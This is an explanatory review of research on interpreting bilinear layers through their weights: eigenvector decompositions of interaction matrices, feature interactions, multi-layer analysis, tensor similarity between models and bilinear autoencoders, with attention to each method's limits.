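Oskin trained language models that differed only in their feed-forward units, which used GELU, ReLU, the sigmoid, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) or operations from fuzzy logic. With the sigmoid and softplus, which always increase as their input increases, he could read what drives a neuron from its weights more reliably than with GELU. ReLU made neurons easier to read but the model less accurate. None of these models had SwiGLU or bilinear layers. In gated models trained by others, he found that nearly half of the components supporting a prediction had negative activations, so ignoring the sign would give the wrong interpretation for many of them.

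His experiments also show why such a comparison has to match models for quality. Three of his eight GELU training runs converged badly, yet they scored 41 to 49 on a measure of how well a neuron's weights reveal the inputs that drive it, while the five good runs scored only 34 to 38. A worse model can therefore have neurons that look easier to interpret, perhaps because it represents less. If bilinear neurons looked more readable than SwiGLU neurons, researchers would first have to check that the bilinear model hadn't simply learned less.

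## Are bilinear layers easier to interpret when their hidden units are set aside?

Setting aside the hidden units makes bilinear layers in small models easier to interpret, up to a point. An analyst can work out from the weights alone which input patterns drive a chosen output of the layer, without examining any hidden unit. This has given clear results in image classifiers. For language models, the evidence is mainly one well-studied circuit and some moderate correlations, and nobody appears to have worked out what even a small bilinear language model computes as a whole.

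### Why an activation function gets in the way

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary feed-forward layers are hard to analyze. The activation function creates interactions among many input features at once, and it makes the neurons a privileged basis, so an analyst can't rewrite the layer in terms of features.

Sharkey had already developed the first reason in 2023. Suppose three features add 2, −3 and 2 to the input of a ReLU unit. Alone, they produce activations of 2, 0 and 2. The first and third together produce 4, and the other two pairs each produce 0. If features interacted only in pairs, we could predict the activation for all three by adding the activations for the pairs and subtracting those for the single features. That gives 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, but the true activation is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. For a bilinear unit, this prediction is always exact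 because the unit's formula contains only products of two features.

Sharkey saw this as a way around superposition. A layer may represent too many features for anyone to list. But we can understand a computer program from its code without listing everything it might do, and he hoped that a small set of pairwise interactions could likewise explain how a layer builds its features.

He also worked out the terms for a one-layer transformer. The bilinear layer's input is the token's embedding plus the outputs of the attention heads. The layer multiplies two linear projections of this sum, which gives terms that combine the embedding with itself, the embedding with a head's output, or one head's output with another's.

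Pearce and colleagues used these terms in a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For one attention head, they listed the interactions that most strongly predict a quotation mark. In 99 of the top 100, an earlier verb of speaking such as "say" or "whisper" interacts with a comma or colon at the current position. They found this rule without running the model on any text.

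### From an output direction to its eigenvectors

The main method of Pearce and colleagues has four steps:

1. Choose an output direction u, such as the direction an image classifier uses to score the digit 5.
2. Add up the symmetric matrices of all the hidden units, weighting each by u·p, where p is the unit's output weights. The sum is the interaction matrix Q for this direction.
3. Find the eigenvectors w of Q and their eigenvalues λ, and rank them by the size of λ. On an input x, each eigenvector contributes λ(w·x)² to the output.
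4. Interpret the leading eigenvectors. In an image model, the embedding weights turn each one into a picture. In a language model, the analyst can look at the texts on which w·x is large, or compare w with known features.

The hidden units matter only in step 2, and any other set of units with the same outputs would give the same Q.

An analyst who already has features for the layer's inputs can skip the eigenvectors. If x is a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, then the output along u is

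Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ(dᵢᵀQdⱼ)

The number dᵢᵀQdⱼ is the strength of the interaction between features i and j. The features can come from an SAE trained on the layer's inputs, and u can be the direction that a second SAE uses to detect one of its features in the layer's output. We can then describe the layer with a table of interactions between input features for each output feature.

The table is large. In the 6-layer language model described below, the SAEs have 2,048 features, so each output feature has about 2.1 million possible pairs. Across all output features, that makes over 4 billion numbers, compared with 3.1 million weights in the layer itself. But each SAE allows only 30 active features per token, so only 465 pairs matter for one output feature on any one token. The method therefore depends on sparse features as well as on the layer's simple formula.

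### Image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The leading eigenvectors for a digit look like the whole digit or one of its strokes. For the digit 5, two of them detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom curve. The eigenvectors for clothing mostly detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

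The model keeps nearly all of its accuracy with only a few eigenvectors per digit. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, keeping 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The later paper reports a drop of 0.01% with a handful per digit. These experiments didn't test how accuracy changes when the model keeps only its most important hidden units, so they don't show that eigenvectors summarize the layer better than hidden units do.

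The eigenvectors are also consistent across training runs. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained models of the same size had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. Even a model with a width of 30 had top eigenvectors with similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 to those of a model ten times as wide. But two layers that compute the same function always have the same eigenvectors for a given output, even if their hidden units differ. The result therefore shows that training produces similar functions, but not whether it produces similar hidden units. Because the eigenvectors don't depend on the choice of hidden units, analysts can use them to compare two models without first matching their neurons.

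Eigenvectors can also reveal overfitting. When the model was trained without regularization, some eigenvectors had large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Pearce and colleagues used these weights to construct a faint pattern for a chosen digit, limited to pixels that are active in less than 1% of images. Adding the pattern to other images made the model misclassify them as that digit more often than adding a scrambled version did, so these weights reflect something that affects the model's behavior.

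Training with random noise added to the images removed most of these edge artifacts and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. The paper's main text says that more noise leads to fewer important eigenvalues, but measurements in its appendix show that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors, each of which uses fewer pixels. Weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors, which fits its tendency toward few hidden units.

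Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on a task with a known rule, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The correct label was "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. They then decomposed the difference between the model's two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector showed the target picture. Earlier researchers had needed several methods, the dataset and a hint to find the rule in the original network.

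This result is impressive, but the task suits the method unusually well because the labeling rule has almost the same form as an eigenvector's contribution. The square (w·x)² is large when x matches w or −w, much as the label is "true" for the target or its negative. The method also couldn't analyze the original network, which wasn't bilinear.

### Language models

The best-studied example in a language model is a negation circuit, which Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked. The model has 6 layers and 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories. One output feature is active after words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its strongest interactions combine a negation feature with a feature that predicts negative words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature has much effect alone, so the layer behaves like a logical AND,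 making positive words more likely when both are active.

The interaction matrix for this output feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A simplified version of the circuit shows why there are two. Let n and s be perpendicular unit vectors for negation and negative sentiment, and let the output be (n·x)(s·x). The interaction matrix for this output has eigenvectors along n + s and n − s, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. If only s is present, with strength 1, the eigenvectors contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If n and s are both present with strength 1, the eigenvectors contribute 1 and 0.

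The two eigenvectors in this example make sense only together. A single product of two readings describes the same function more simply, and it has the form of a hidden unit with g = n and v = s. So an analyst who sets the hidden units aside may still find that the clearest description looks like a hidden unit. Pearce and colleagues didn't compare the circuit with the layer's own 2,048 hidden units, so we don't know whether any of them computes something similar.

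The two eigenvectors' combined contribution had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues repeated the calculation for many SAE features in three bilinear transformers with 33, 162 and 335 million parameters. On tokens where a feature was active, the average correlation with one eigenvector was about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had correlations above 0.75.

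These results suggest that the strongest activations often have simple causes. But a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance, so much of a typical feature's activation can remain unexplained.

The results also depend heavily on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer for different lengths of time:

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Average correlation with two eigenvectors |
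|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The SAEs reconstructed the same layer's output almost equally well. Whether a bilinear layer looks simple therefore depends on the output directions the analyst chooses, and reconstruction quality, the usual measure of an SAE, is a poor guide to whether those directions are good.

### Several layers at once

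Applying the eigenvector method to one layer after another quickly becomes impractical. Each eigenvector of the last layer serves as an output direction for the layer before it, and each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors. With a width of 300, two layers give up to 90,000 eigenvectors for each output, and three layers give up to 27 million.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) avoids this growth with an algorithm called ODT. The algorithm first changes the coordinates between layers so that each layer's tensor preserves lengths and angles. At every connection between layers, it then calculates how much each direction matters to the function of the whole network and discards the least important ones. Because ODT works with each layer's full tensor, the result does not depend on the original hidden units.

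They tested it on a three-layer bilinear network that recognizes digits in photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy. The network kept this accuracy when they removed about 70% of the dimensions between layers. By one measure of effective size, each of the four connections used only 2 to 13 dimensions. Analyzing each layer separately gave 83 to 229, so with the global calculation they found structure that a layer-by-layer analysis missed.

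Most of that structure is linear. The network adds a constant 1 to its activations between layers, and products with this constant made up about 90% of the size of the first two layers' interaction matrices. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so only the last layer multiplied features together extensively. The algorithm usefully identified this from the weights, but the linearity also made the network easier to understand than three layers of quadratic functions might have been. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with more interactions across layers to be harder to understand.

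Their networks were also slightly less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth, scoring 83.8% against 85.7% with one layer and 86.5% against 88.0% with four. In language modeling, Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. That may be a small disadvantage when data is plentiful. When data is scarce, training on it repeatedly may not close the gap, because Dooms and colleagues found that extra passes over the same data sometimes helped ReLU networks but not bilinear ones.

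### Comparing whole models

Researchers can also use the tensor to test whether two models compute the same function. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) defines a cosine similarity between the tensors of entire models. It equals 1 exactly when one model's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

For example, the units x₁² and x₂² sum to the same output as the units x₁(x₁ + 2x₂) and x₂(x₂ − 2x₁). If we list each pair's gate, value and output weights as one long vector, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.65. But the tensor similarity is 1, because the two pairs have the same interaction matrices.

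The score depends on the expected product of the two models' outputs when every input coordinate is an independent draw from a normal distribution. For two quadratic outputs with interaction matrices Q and R, this is

2·tr(QR) + tr(Q)·tr(R)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Computing it requires no data. For deeper models, the method works through the layers one at a time and never has to build the enormous tensor of the whole network.

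Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the score to detect a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. They continued training a house-number classifier after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labeling those images as 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%. The table shows how well different measures separated versions of the model saved before the change from those saved after it. Each number is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

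| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. The tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and showed which output was affected. But it doesn't show what the trigger looks like, and it requires an earlier, clean version of the model for comparison. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments detect changes better than they identify the components responsible.

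A score below 1 is also harder to interpret than a score of exactly 1, because real activations aren't independent normal variables. Two models could get a high score even though they differ substantially on the rare inputs that matter, or a low score even though they differ mainly on inputs that never occur.

They also trained a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention and compared 101 checkpoints. Tensor similarity showed several distinct stages of training, whereas other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Tensor similarity is therefore useful for deciding when in training to look for a new mechanism, but it doesn't explain the mechanism.

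### Quadratic features for ordinary models

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2026) uses quadratic functions of a model's activations as features. An ordinary SAE reconstructs an activation vector x, whereas a bilinear autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of all products of two entries of x. Each of its features has activation xᵀWx for some matrix W. The method doesn't require a bilinear language model, and the paper demonstrates it on activations from Qwen 3.5.

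In the simplest version, each feature is a single square, (w·x)². In another version, each feature combines a few squares from a shared list. For example, the sum of (w₁·x)² and (w₂·x)² measures how strongly x lies in the plane of w₁ and w₂, regardless of its direction there. This suits concepts that vary in more than one dimension, such as years. In a hand-picked example, one feature responds to years and arranges them in a recognizable geometric pattern.

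Dooms and colleagues report that features built from several squares systematically reduce reconstruction error in language models. They also find that different versions of the autoencoder recover the same subspace of the input but divide it into different features. Similarly, a single output of a bilinear layer can determine the space its units read without determining the units themselves. So the subspace seems more reliable than the individual features, which depend partly on the kind of feature the analyst chose to look for.

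### Where eigenvectors can mislead

Eigenvectors are not much use to an analyst without meaningful output directions. In the last layer of an image classifier, each class has its own direction. In the middle of a language model, the directions usually come from an SAE, which must be trained on data and reconstructs activations imperfectly. The SAE's quality then limits how well the analysis can describe what the layer computes, even though the decomposition of the layer is exact.

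Pearce and colleagues also tried a method that derives output directions from the layer's tensor alone, by finding the few directions that account for most of its size. On MNIST, the most important direction distinguishes 1, 4 and 7, which have a strong vertical stroke, from digits with a prominent horizontal stroke, mainly 5. This distinction makes some sense, but they didn't find the direction easier to interpret than the digits' own directions. The method also requires the output directions to be perpendicular, another arbitrary condition.

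Requiring the eigenvectors of each output to be perpendicular has the same drawback. In one MNIST model, the three images that most strongly activate the leading eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. Another eigenvector, with a negative eigenvalue, detects a horizontal line in the middle of the image and probably cancels this response. An analyst who looked only at the leading eigenvector would conclude that the model confuses 1 with 4.

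The square creates a different problem, because (w·x)² is the same at x and −x. An eigenvector can therefore represent one pattern in its positive weights and another in its negative weights. Some eigenvectors for the digit 1 combine two strokes with different slopes this way. Such an eigenvector's contribution is large if only one of the strokes is present and smaller if both are.

This kind of merging may be much more common in language models. Suppose two features, with strengths a and b, never occur on the same token, so that ab is always zero. Then

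(a + b)² = a² + b²

on every input the layer receives, and one eigenvector can do the work of two. Weight decay even encourages this. By the formula from the section on training, two separate squares have a penalty of 3.00, while the merged square has a penalty of 2.38. Most pairs of features in a language model rarely occur together, so training may have little reason to keep them apart.

Pearce and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical version of MNIST in which each digit occupies only one quarter of the image. A single eigenvector could then contain four unrelated patterns, one for each quarter. They also found a mild case of this mixing in the one-layer TinyStories model. For the word "swim", the leading eigenvector responds both to "love to", which can come before many verbs, and to text about putting on clothes, which can come before "swimsuit". Other eigenvectors for the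 same word were clearer, including one for stories about aquatic animals.

The argument about merged squares also applies to hidden units, since a unit with g = v can compute (a + b)². Replacing neurons with eigenvectors therefore doesn't remove this cause of polysemanticity. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs, to the layer's tensor. This would also remove the requirement that directions be perpendicular.

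### A weaker basis or a simpler function?

The second reason *Weight-based Decomposition* gives is that an activation function makes the neurons a privileged basis. This suggests that bilinear layers are easier to analyze because their hidden basis is less privileged. But as earlier sections showed, a bilinear layer's formula rules out rotations of the hidden vector, and its outputs together almost always determine its hidden units. If these methods required a weakly privileged hidden basis, most of them shouldn't work on bilinear layers.

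We can separate the two explanations by imagining a layer whose hidden units compute cubes, (v·x)³. Even a single output of such a layer can determine its units. We could still describe each output by a table of coefficients, with entries for triples of inputs instead of pairs, and rewrite it in terms of any input features. The tensor similarity would work too, because its definition covers polynomials of any degree. These methods therefore depend on the layer being a polynomial, not on its units being ambiguous.

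Bilinear layers are also easier to interpret because their outputs are only quadratic in their inputs. With 2,048 input features, a quadratic output has 2.1 million possible pairs, while a cubic output has 1.4 billion possible triples. Stacking layers raises the degree: a network of L bilinear layers can compute polynomials of degree 2ᴸ, which is 64 for six layers, without counting attention. This helps explain why progress on single layers hasn't yet led to a full account of a small language model.

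The eigenvector method, by contrast, depends on the freedom to rewrite a single quadratic output as squares along perpendicular directions. This freedom exists within each output separately, even when all the outputs together fix the hidden units. Most cubic functions can't be rewritten as cubes along perpendicular directions.

Part of the same analysis applies to a SwiGLU layer, because the layer's even part is a bilinear layer multiplied by one half, which gives each output an interaction matrix with eigenvectors. These eigenvectors don't fully describe the layer, because its odd part also affects the output. They exist even though the Swish gate leaves less freedom to change the hidden units than a bilinear layer does.

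The polynomial formula lets researchers set the hidden units aside, but that isn't always the best choice. Hidden units have two advantages over eigenvectors. They don't have to be perpendicular, and all the outputs share them. A fair test would describe the same layer of a bilinear language model with its hidden units, with eigenvectors and with interactions between SAE features. It would allow each description the same number of components and measure how well each predicts the effects of interventions. The published experiments evaluate eigenvectors and SAE features but don't compare them with the layer's hidden units.
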